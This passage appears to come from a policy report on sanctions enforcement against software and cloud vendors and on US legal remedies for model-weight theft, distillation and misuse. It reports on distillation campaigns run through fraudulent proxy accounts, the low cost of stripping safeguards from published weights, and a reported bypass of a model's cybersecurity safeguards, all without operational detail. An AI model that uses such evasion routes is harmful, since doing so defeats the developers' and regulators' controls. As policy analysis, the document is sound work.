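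A company on OFAC's sanctions list is "blocked". Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, an unlisted company is also blocked if listed parties own at least half of it. A vendor therefore has to know who owns its customers.

Sanctions have no equivalent of BIS's threshold for rented computing power. A US cloud provider may not rent even one chip for one hour to a company on the SDN List, whether the chip is in Norway or Virginia.

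Civil liability is generally strict, so OFAC can fine a company that did not know its customer was blocked. Resale to Iran is a partial exception. If a vendor supplies a company in a third country, which then supplies Iran, the vendor is liable only if it had "knowledge or reason to know" that the goods or services were specifically for Iran. This standard is still easier to prove than knowledge under the EAR, because a vendor can have reason to know something that it carelessly overlooked.

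The maximum civil fine for each violation of the 1977 Act is about $378,000 (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC seldom starts from the maximum. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export and Sanctions Penalties Increased*, if the company reported the violation itself and the case is not "egregious", the starting point is half the transaction's value, up to a cap. For a $1,000 software subscription, that is $500. If the case is egregious and the company didn't report it, the starting point is the maximum, about $378,000 for the same subscription. OFAC then adjusts the figure, much as BIS does. OFAC moved its penalty provisions to a new part of its regulations in September 2026, but according to Baker McKenzie the new text records existing practice.

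### How Microsoft's software reached banned customers

OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 apparent sanctions violations by Microsoft and its Irish and Russian subsidiaries between July 2012 and April 2019. The companies had sold or activated about $12.1 million worth of software licences, or provided related services, for banned customers. Of the apparent violations, 1,252 involved sanctions on Russia and Russian-occupied Crimea, 54 involved Cuba, 30 Iran and three Syria.

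The sales came through volume licensing, in which an organisation buys many licences in one deal. In Russia, Microsoft's local staff helped resellers find customers and negotiate bulk agreements. The reseller and the customer then agreed on the final price and signed a supply contract. Microsoft Ireland billed the reseller once a year, and the reseller billed the customer.

The resellers signed contracts with the customers and collected their payments, so they must have had some name for each one. But in some programmes Microsoft did not receive or otherwise obtain complete and accurate information about the final customers. OFAC did not say whether the resellers deliberately hid anything or knew that these customers were under sanctions.

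After the sale, the customer downloaded the software from Microsoft, activated it with a product key and came back for updates. At least some of these steps used servers in the United States, so Microsoft was providing a service from the United States to a blocked company in Moscow, even though it billed only a reseller.

Microsoft also missed banned customers even when it had their details. Its screening system did not combine names, addresses and tax numbers held in different databases. The system overlooked companies that were blocked because of their owners, and failed to match names in Cyrillic or Chinese script, which many customers in Russia and China used in their orders. Microsoft was also slow to recheck existing customers when OFAC changed the SDN List. The Syria regulations that Microsoft broke are no longer in force, but Thompson Hine's *OFAC Amends Remaining Syria-Related Sanctions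 Regulations* (2025) explains that OFAC kept sanctions on people responsible for abuses under the Assad government.

Some Microsoft employees in Russia worked around the screening. OFAC had listed Stroygazmontazh, a Russian oil and gas company, in 2014, and Microsoft at first rejected one of its subsidiaries as a customer. The employees then placed the subsidiary's orders under a pseudonym.

BIS brought a smaller case against Microsoft over seven deals in 2016 and 2017, because the EAR covers software and the two customers were on the Entity List. According to BIS's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023), one was a Russian federal institution involved in building the bridge to Crimea, and the other builds the Russian Navy's warships. Microsoft's Russian employees ordered software licences for the first in the names of unlisted parties. For the shipbuilder,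 extra licences were added to the agreements of its unlisted affiliates.

### What Microsoft paid and changed

OFAC could have fined Microsoft up to $404.6 million. It classed the case as non-egregious and self-reported, which gave a starting point of about $6 million. It then halved that to $2.98 million, or 0.7% of the maximum. BIS set a penalty of $624,013 but credited $276,382 for the OFAC settlement, so Microsoft paid about $3.33 million in total.

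This was lenient, given that OFAC accused Microsoft of "reckless disregard" for sanctions and said it had supplied more than 100 blocked parties. In Microsoft's favour, OFAC had no evidence that the company's managers or anyone in its US offices knew about the sales at the time. Microsoft had also found the violations in a review it began voluntarily, in which more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers went through the correspondence.

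Microsoft closed the blocked customers' accounts and deactivated the licence keys they needed to activate its programs. It also cut the number of resellers it used in Russia and vetted the rest. Before it suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022, a special desk had to check who the final customer was and approve each Russian service contract. Microsoft now screens customers continuously instead of only when they buy something.

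### SAP and its cloud subsidiaries

The German software company SAP had much clearer warnings. OFAC (2021) described 190 apparent violations between 2013 and 2018, worth about $3.7 million. Most were sales of maintenance and updates. Resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia sold SAP's products to companies that passed them on to users in Iran. SAP's staff called these companies "pass-through entities", and some managers knew where the software was going.

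SAP is not an American company, but it delivered the software from servers in the United States. The evidence came from those servers' records, which showed downloads to internet protocol (IP) addresses in Iran. An IP address usually indicates the user's country. An internal audit recommended in 2006 that SAP check users' locations. Later audits repeated the warning, and the executive board heard about the problem in 2010, but SAP did not start screening IP addresses until 2015. Some of the resellers advertised their Iranian business on their websites.

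In eight of the 190 violations, two of SAP's US subsidiaries sold cloud subscriptions to customers in other countries who gave access to people in Iran. Kelley Drye's *Over $8 Million in Fines* puts the number of people in Iran given access at 2,360. SAP had bought several cloud businesses from 2011 onwards, found that their sanctions controls were weak or missing, and let them keep operating largely as before. The sales were unlawful even if nobody in Iran received a copy of the software. Arnold & Porter's *Sanctions-as-a-Service* (2021) describes the case as US regulators extending sanctions enforcement to cloud services.

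OFAC started with a penalty of $1.32 million and raised it to $2.13 million because SAP had ignored so many warnings. SAP didn't pay this separately because its larger payments to BIS and the Justice Department covered it. The US Department of Justice's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of Its Software Products* put the combined penalties at more than $8 million and the cost of SAP's remedial work at more than $27 million. SAP blocked downloads from Iran, closed the accounts of users there and dropped the resellers involved. BIS also required three audits over three years.

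### Amazon's spelling problem

The Amazon case involved no resellers. OFAC (2020) found that between 2011 and 2018 Amazon accepted orders from people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, from embassies of sanctioned countries and from people on the SDN List. The orders were mainly for cheap retail goods and services, not cloud computing. Amazon's automatic screening missed an address in "Yalta, Krimea", and in several hundred instances it missed people on the list even though their names and addresses were spelled correctly.

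The case shows how strict liability works when the vendor already has the information. Nobody deceived Amazon, and OFAC did not accuse it of wanting to serve these customers.

| Vendor | Value of transactions | Maximum OFAC fine | OFAC settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2023) | $12.1 million | $404.6 million | $2.98 million |
| SAP (2021) | $3.7 million | $56.0 million | $2.13 million |
| Amazon (2020) | $269,000 | $1,038.2 million | $134,523 |

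Amazon had the smallest sales but by far the largest potential fine, because the maximum applies to each violation and Amazon processed many small orders. Its settlement was half the value of the transactions, in line with the guidelines for an ordinary self-reported case.

### Newer cases

In December 2025 Exodus, a US company that provides free software for storing cryptocurrency, agreed to settle with OFAC for $3.1 million, slightly more than Microsoft's settlement with the agency. Its violations consisted of answering support questions. Mondaq's *OFAC Settlement With Blockchain Wallet Provider Spotlights Sanctions Risks* reports that on 254 occasions staff helped users who said they were in Iran. On 12 of those occasions staff suggested using a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location, and OFAC classed those 12 violations as egregious. Exodus's terms of use already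 prohibited customers in Iran, but OFAC faulted the company for doing too little to enforce them.

If answering a support question is a service, a model's answer to a user in Tehran is probably one too. A developer would need a licence or an exemption to provide it, and a line in its terms of use wouldn't be enough.

The settlement with Extreme Networks, announced on 27 October 2026, involved a distributor. Legal 500's *OFAC Settlement, DOJ NPA Highlight Russia Sanctions Risk In Acquisitions* (2026) describes Extreme as a provider of AI and cloud networking, but the violations concerned network equipment, software and related services, not rented computing power. The customer made Russian anti-aircraft missile systems and was blocked because of its owner. Extreme's Russian subsidiary dealt with the customer directly while naming another company as the end user.

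Extreme's central compliance team screened and approved all nine orders, although seven contained the missile maker's email addresses or delivery address. National Law Review's *Sanctions Due Diligence Failures Lead to OFAC Settlement* reports that in 2020 Extreme's distributor supplied the missile maker's website, and Extreme then questioned the customer's military links. The distributor substituted the other company's website, and Extreme accepted that the first had been a mistake. OFAC treated the case as egregious and settled for $1.53 million. With the criminal penalties included and a credit deducted, Extreme owed about $2 million.

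### Could the same approach work for AI services?

These cases suggest that a vendor can reasonably be held liable for customers it reaches through resellers, even when it supplies nothing physical. The law has to cover services and say who is barred, so that the vendor can check customers against a list or a map. The vendor also needs a way to cut off a customer it discovers later, as Microsoft could by deactivating a licence key and SAP could by closing an account.

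An AI developer that runs its own model is in a similar position to SAP. Suppose a Californian developer sells access through a reseller in Dubai, and one of the reseller's customers is an Iranian oil company on the SDN List. The developer is providing a service to a blocked company, however few questions the company asks and wherever the chips are. Once the developer finds out, it can end the company's access within minutes.

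A model developer may find it harder to detect banned customers than SAP did, because SAP's Iranian users downloaded software directly, which revealed their IP addresses. If a Dubai reseller passes every request through its own server, the developer sees only an address in Dubai. The developer would have to make the reseller disclose its customers' names and locations, and then verify them. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot cut off a banned customer's access.

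### Where the comparison breaks down

The US government has placed many Chinese technology companies under narrower restrictions. Megaspeed and Alibaba's unit Apex, for instance, are on BIS's Entity List, which does not ban services in general. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, has been on a separate Treasury list since 2021, which stops Americans from investing in its shares but not from selling to it. The US also has no embargo on China comparable to the one on Iran. A US developer that sells model access to an ordinary company in Beijing therefore doesn't usually violate sanctions.

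The Treasury could block more Chinese companies without waiting for Congress. But if it blocked Alibaba, Americans would have to freeze the company's property and stop almost all trade with it, including trade unrelated to AI. A ban on particular services would be less disruptive. OFAC announced such a ban in June 2024, prohibiting Americans from providing cloud services for certain business and design software to anyone in Russia from that September. A similar ban for AI could name Chinese companies and forbid only rented computing power and model access.

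The penalties in these cases were also tiny beside the vendors' revenue. Microsoft's revenue was about $212 billion in its 2023 financial year, so its $3.33 million penalty equalled roughly eight minutes of revenue. The penalty was about 27% of the unlawful sales, and because an extra software licence costs very little to sell, Microsoft may still have made a profit on them before legal fees. SAP's remedial work cost more than three times as much as its penalties, so an investigation may cost a vendor more than the fine.

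OFAC could impose much larger fines under existing law. In May 2026 the Indian company Adani Enterprises agreed to pay $275 million for using US banks to buy gas that apparently came from Iran. Mondaq's *Ignoring Red Flags Results In $275M Penalty* notes that this was more than 70% of the maximum, and that OFAC considered the case egregious and Adani had not reported it.

Microsoft, SAP and Amazon all reported their own violations. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that Extreme did so only when a news publication was about to expose its sales, and OFAC still gave it credit for reporting. If OFAC fined such companies as heavily as it fined Adani, fewer would look through their old sales for violations, and OFAC might never have learned about most of Microsoft's 1,339 violations.

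## Can the law stop the transfer of a model?

US courts can punish people who steal an AI model or lie to get access to it, but can rarely get the model back. Microsoft could switch off software that resellers had sold to banned customers because the programs needed a valid licence key, but a copied model runs without a key or any further contact with its developer. As of early December 2026, no US export control is aimed specifically at model weights, and training one model on another's answers is not in itself a crime.

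A model's abilities can reach an outsider in three ways. Somebody can copy the weights without permission, the developer can publish them, or the outsider can use the model through an API and train a new model on its answers.

### The control BIS never enforced

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced models and classified those weights as 4E091 on its list of controlled items. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, applied the requirement to any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (individual calculations).

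DeepSeek's V3 gives an idea of how high this threshold was. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The threshold was about 30 times higher. BIS counted operations because models trained with more computing power tend to perform better. But it acknowledged that better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold would probably have missed a growing number of capable models.

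BIS would normally have refused a licence for most countries. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries could have stored the weights in most of the world without a licence if they took specified security measures. BIS was strict because it thought a single diversion could permanently give a terrorist group a model's abilities, and that it would be hard to stop further copies from spreading.

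The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips made with US technology. A German developer using Nvidia's chips could have needed a US licence to send its model to a Brazilian customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* added a red flag for cloud providers that helped to train such a model for companies from certain countries, because the provider might be exporting the weights when the customer collected the finished model.

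BIS exempted published weights because it knew of no published model above the threshold and judged that, for now, the benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. It also exempted unpublished models weaker than the best published one, because nobody would have reason to steal them.

The 4E091 control would therefore have covered fewer models whenever anyone, including a Chinese company, published a better one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that in September 2026 a US developer found that a published model from the Chinese company Zhipu was comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier because of such abilities. If Zhipu's model had also matched it across a range of other tests,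 4E091 might no longer have covered Mythos Preview.

Morrison Foerster recalls that BIS abandoned the scheme in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, amid protests from industry and US allies. The November 2026 rule formally removed 4E091, and Holland & Knight notes that it also removed the provision on models trained abroad. BIS confirmed that it had never enforced either measure, so there is no record of how well the control would have worked.

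### Stolen and leaked weights

The EAR still apply to unpublished software and technology. Without 4E091, most model weights probably belong in EAR99, the category for items subject to the EAR but not individually listed. EAR99 items can go to most buyers in most countries without a licence, but not to Iran, to companies on the Entity List or for prohibited uses such as nuclear weapons. A US developer would need a licence to send its unpublished weights to Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, but probably not to send them to an unlisted Chinese company for commercial use. It would need a licence to send an H100 to either company.

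Few developers want to give their best model to a competitor, so theft is the more realistic danger. Unpublished weights fit the legal definition of a trade secret well, as long as the developer has taken reasonable steps to protect them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the developer sue the thief and anyone who uses the weights knowing, or having reason to know, that they were stolen. Prosecutors can also bring charges under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with companies in China.

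Ding lived in California, where the authorities could arrest him. In extraordinary cases, a judge can also order officers to seize stolen secrets before the thief hears about the lawsuit. A seizure helps if the only copy is on a laptop, but not if there are other copies on servers in several countries.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. It clearly covers an outsider who breaks into a developer's servers, but it covers a disloyal employee less clearly. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken this law when he looked up a number plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database. An engineer who copies weights she is allowed to work with could make the same argument, though it wouldn't help her against a trade-secret claim.

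Two leaks show how hard it is to recover copies of a model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on an online forum. Meta got some websites to take them down but couldn't retrieve the copies people had already made. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral, a French developer, had supplied for early access. Mistral had hidden an identifying pattern, called a watermark, in the file. A watermark can help a developer trace a leak, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the model.

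### Published weights

The EAR generally stop applying to a model's weights once the developer publishes them. Section 734.7 excludes unclassified software and technology that anyone may obtain and pass on freely, including from a public website. A US developer can therefore publish a model's weights for everyone, including the Chinese military, but would need a licence to email unpublished weights to a company on the Entity List.

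The meaning of "published" is somewhat unclear. Some developers release weights but restrict who may redistribute them, and those weights may not qualify. The definition also doesn't specify who must have made the material public, so someone who downloads stolen weights from a public website could argue that export law no longer covers the weights.

BIS could narrow the exclusion, but the First Amendment's protection of speech may limit how far it can go. Courts considered this problem in the 1990s, when exporting encryption software required a licence and the government treated posting the code online as an export. Daniel Bernstein sued over an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him in Bernstein v. Department of Justice. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain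 ideas to each other, and that officials had too much freedom to refuse permission to publish it.

The appeals court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place, so Bernstein is not a binding precedent. Junger v. Daley (2000) is still binding in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption code on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but the government may regulate what the code does if it has a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

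The litigation over gun files is a closer comparison for weights. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. A federal appeals court refused in 2016 to suspend the restriction while the company's lawsuit continued. The State Department dropped its opposition in a 2018 settlement, but several states sued to keep the files offline.

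In 2020 BIS took over responsibility for the files and made an exception to the rule on published material. A file that is ready to feed into a 3D printer or similar machine to make a gun remains subject to the EAR even when it is on a public website. Another appeals court let the handover proceed in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision. Neither appeals court decided whether the Constitution protects the files.

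Weights resemble a gun file more than source code, because people rarely read them and computers can run them directly. The government could use that similarity to defend an exception for dangerous models. A developer could reply that researchers study published weights and build on them, which BIS itself counted as a benefit in January 2025. A court might well accept some regulation of what models do, but it would probably be more suspicious of a rule that required developers to get permission before publishing. A US restriction on American developers wouldn't stop Zhipu from publishing its models in China.

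No one can make later holders return a public file, either. A person who downloads a published model has normally broken no law, and many developers use standard licences that they cannot revoke. If BIS narrowed the exclusion, the change could restrict future exports from the United States but would hardly affect copies already abroad. A developer that regrets publishing can delete its own copy and ask websites to delete theirs. Any safeguards in the model offer limited protection. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing them from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power.

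### Training on another model's answers

A customer can acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation without having its weights. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Anthropic's Claude models. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

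Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It alleges that the three companies used proxy services, which open accounts with US developers and cloud platforms and resell the access. One of these services had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. These resellers hid the real buyers from the supplier, much as Lui allegedly did with servers, but didn't have to disguise any shipments.

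Anthropic based its accusations on technical records, which it says it could match to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its products, and no court has ruled on the evidence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited nearly 200 million exchanges in September, and that Moonshot has denied an accusation about its later Kimi K3 model. China's government has rejected the US claims and threatened "countermeasures", according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

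Distillation is a common training method. Anthropic acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, a US company, trained one of its models on answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models. It also notes that US developers have themselves faced accusations of training on pirated books. Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's accusation in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic's strongest complaint is about the false accounts and the breach of its terms.

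The developer's simplest claim is for breach of contract, because its terms forbid this use. But it has already received payment for the answers, and it would struggle to prove how much business it lost to a rival model. Copyright is unlikely to help, because US law requires a human author and a model's answers generally have none.

A trade-secret claim is more promising but uncertain. The 2016 Act allows reverse engineering, or learning how a product works by studying it, and a distiller can argue that this is what it did. But the Act also treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, which helps a developer that sold access to someone using a false identity.

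Compulife Software v. Newman (2020) offers the developer some support. The defendants used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website where anyone could request one. A federal appeals court held that collecting so many could amount to stealing the secret database behind the website, even though each quote was public. A developer could argue that its model is like that database, although distillation gives the customer only an approximation of the model.

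The computer-crime law is easier to use after the developer has banned a customer. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke this law by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. A distiller that is told to stop and returns under a new name is in a similar position. Prosecutors could also consider wire fraud charges, since the Supreme Court held in Kousisis v. United States (2025) that they need not prove the defendant meant to cause the victim a financial loss.

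In the hypothetical chain, a Chinese subsidiary buys model access through a reseller. If the subsidiary trains its own model on the answers, the developer can close the reseller's account and sue for breach of contract. BIS would have no obvious violation to penalise, because the subsidiary received only the model's answers and not its weights.

### Threats of penalties

In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to crack down on foreign companies that exploit US models, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). The same month, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the bill would require the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly extract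 results from US models. The government would then have to consider adding them to the Entity List or imposing sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977.

On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that both penalties would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property. That condition matters because The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* states that distillation is not illegal. The article also reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at meetings in Chengdu that month. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

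*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October that members of both parties had proposed having a federal standards agency write guidance on these attacks. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Huizenga's bill was evidently still not law on 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it.

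Adding a distiller to the Entity List would make it harder for the distiller to buy chips but, unlike blocking sanctions, would not in itself forbid US developers from selling it API access. Zhipu had been on the list for more than a year and a half when it published the model that worried the House committee.

### Stolen accounts

A supplier has a much stronger case when someone resells access stolen from its customers. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that the group had used stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers, to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and had sold access to others. Some of the buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities.

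Microsoft relied on the computer-crime law, which also allows civil claims, and on laws covering copyright protection, trademarks and racketeering. The account holders had not consented, so the defendants could hardly claim permission. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on, which disrupted the business at once. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Collecting damages in four countries, by contrast, would be slow and might fail.

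### An export order for API access

The AI Diffusion Rule had placed no new restrictions on API access. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 Following US Export Control Directive* describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks.

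The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes the company as saying it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic could switch off the models much faster than BIS could recover a shipment of servers, but doing so also cut off every American customer.

The government's authority to do this is doubtful. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But an API user normally receives answers, not the model itself, and BIS had long treated similar online services as outside the EAR. Legion, a US company with software developers in Canada, sued less than two weeks after losing access. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim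 that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential".

Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July and had never explained them. Lifting them probably left a court little reason to decide whether the order was lawful. Commerce might try the same approach again, and a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to comply.

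### Why rules made for goods work badly

When smugglers divert a server, it is missing from where it should be. The brokers in the Supermicro case allegedly needed thousands of dummy servers to hide this from an inspector. But when someone copies a developer's weights, the developer still has the original and may not discover the theft for months.

Officers can also intercept a server in transit, as they did in Operation Gatekeeper. A file sent over the internet does not pass through a border post where an officer could inspect it, and the sender can encrypt it.

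Copying a model costs almost nothing, so there may be no large payment to trace, unlike in the Earthmade case. This also weakens the penalty, because a fine of twice the transaction's value would be little or nothing if the company gave the file away. BIS may then have to rely on the fixed maximum of about $374,000 per violation, which is very little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

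Unlike servers, which have serial numbers, model weights carry no identifying mark unless the developer adds a watermark. Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American phone networks after US officials decided it was a security risk. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that AI models are far harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

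Checks on new customers may also find nothing wrong, because a customer may break the rules only after the supplier has approved it. The person who leaked LLaMA may have been one of Meta's approved researchers. A software company can open an API account for its own product and a year later start distilling the model, or sell records of its conversations with it. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers already buy such records from third parties with legitimate accounts. Closing those accounts doesn't recover the records already sold.

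### What suppliers can still control

The size of the weights gives developers some protection against theft. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Sending them over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 15 hours, and a developer that limits how much data can leave its servers has a chance of noticing the transfer. But at 10 gigabits per second, which many data centres can provide, it would take about nine minutes. The weights would also fit on a portable drive.

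Only a few companies develop the most capable unpublished models, and they run them with a few cloud providers, so the business resembles opioid distribution more than gun sales. A regulator could supervise these companies' security directly instead of pursuing everyone who might later hold a copy. In 2025, BIS would have required security measures for storing some weights abroad, but that requirement disappeared along with 4E091.

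People who copy a model also need chips. One server with eight H200s has enough memory to hold V3, so chip controls won't stop a small company from running a model of that size. Serving millions of users or training a successor takes far more chips. Distillation doesn't remove this need, and, as The Straits Times points out, it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

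A developer can close API accounts without waiting for a court or regulator. The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that efforts to block distillation have slowed Chinese developers. A distiller keeps the answers it has collected, but it needs continued access to learn from newer models. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. If MiniMax had already lost its accounts, it would have had to wait for a reseller to open new ones.

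## Can victims of misuse sue the cloud host or the model's seller?

Closing a distiller's account protects the developer but doesn't help people a customer has already harmed, who can sue the supplier for damages. In the United States, they will usually lose against a firm that only rented out computing power, even if the firm had been warned about the customer. A company that runs its own model faces a greater risk of liability because the harmful answer came from its own product. In the European Union, a host that ignores a clear warning loses an important legal protection, but the victim still needs a national law that makes the host pay.

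Suppose a start-up lawfully rents advanced chips and uses them to imitate voices on the telephone. It convinces a pensioner in Ohio that her grandson is in jail, collects $40,000 for his bail and disappears. The cloud provider is still in business, so her lawyer will try to recover the money from it.

### What the pensioner would have to prove

In a negligence claim, the pensioner must first show that the provider owed her a duty of care. US courts readily find a duty when a firm's own conduct creates a danger, but they don't generally require one person to protect another from a third party. The exceptions mostly depend on a special relationship. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatened to kill an identifiable woman had to take reasonable care to protect her. A cloud provider's relationship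 with its customers is much looser than a therapist's with a patient, and it has no relationship with the people those customers telephone.

The harm must also have been foreseeable. Every cloud provider knows that some people use AI for fraud, but it can't tell from that which customer to refuse. A police letter naming the start-up would identify the customer, much as the mother's call warned the Missouri gun shop about her daughter. The provider could still argue that the fraudster's own crime broke the chain of causation, which is how the ammonium nitrate manufacturers defeated the Oklahoma City claim. That argument is weaker if the police had warned the provider about that crime.

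The claim is also difficult because the pensioner lost only money. Many states restrict negligence claims for financial loss when the defendant has not injured anyone or damaged any property, partly because such losses can spread almost without limit.

She would have a better case against a company that sold the voice-cloning tool and ran it on its own servers. That company designed the tool, received every request and could have refused to imitate a voice without the speaker's consent. Her lawyer could base the claim on the company's own decisions rather than its failure to control someone else.

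### Twitter v. Taamneh

A victim can also argue that the provider helped the wrongdoer. The leading case arose from an attack on 1 January 2017, when a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a 2016 law that lets US victims of international terrorism claim damages from anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance".

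According to Midpage's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, the family alleged that the platforms had knowingly allowed ISIS content, recommended it to users through their algorithms, and profited from the advertising beside it. The family also alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue from some ISIS videos. The trial court dismissed the claim, and an appeals court revived it.

On 18 May 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", as quoted in Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

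Congress had told courts to follow Halberstam v. Welch (1983), in which a burglar's partner had to pay damages for a murder he committed during a burglary, although she wasn't there. She had continuously helped his trade in stolen goods by keeping the accounts and typing letters, and she knew roughly what her help was for. The platforms had much less to do with the Istanbul attack. ISIS members could open accounts like anyone else, the algorithms treated their posts the same way as other posts, and the family didn't allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the shooting. Thomas treated the failure to remove ISIS's accounts as inaction, and the family had identified no separate duty to remove them. He compared the platforms to telephone companies, which do not become accomplices when criminals make calls.

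The Court left some room for other claims. Frost Brown Todd's *Supreme Court Defines Limits of Social Media Company Liability* notes that the outcome could differ for a company that provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells very dangerous products. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately to stress the opinion's limits, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. A model that gives reliable instructions for making a biological weapon might count as a very dangerous product, but ordinary rented processors probably would not.

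### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications, a US internet provider, received complaints about particular customers, whereas the platforms in Taamneh did not know about the particular gunman. A monitoring company sent Cox more than 160,000 notices linking subscribers' internet addresses to illegal copying of music. Cox warned some subscribers and suspended others, but it cut off only 32 for copyright infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands in the same period for not paying their bills. Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* reports that the manager in charge of piracy complaints told his team to "F the DMCA" (the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998).

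Sony and other music companies sued Cox Communications in 2018, and a jury awarded them $1 billion the following year. In 2024 an appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement (contributing to someone else's breach of copyright). It reasoned that Cox had supplied a service knowing that customers would use it to infringe (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, 2026).

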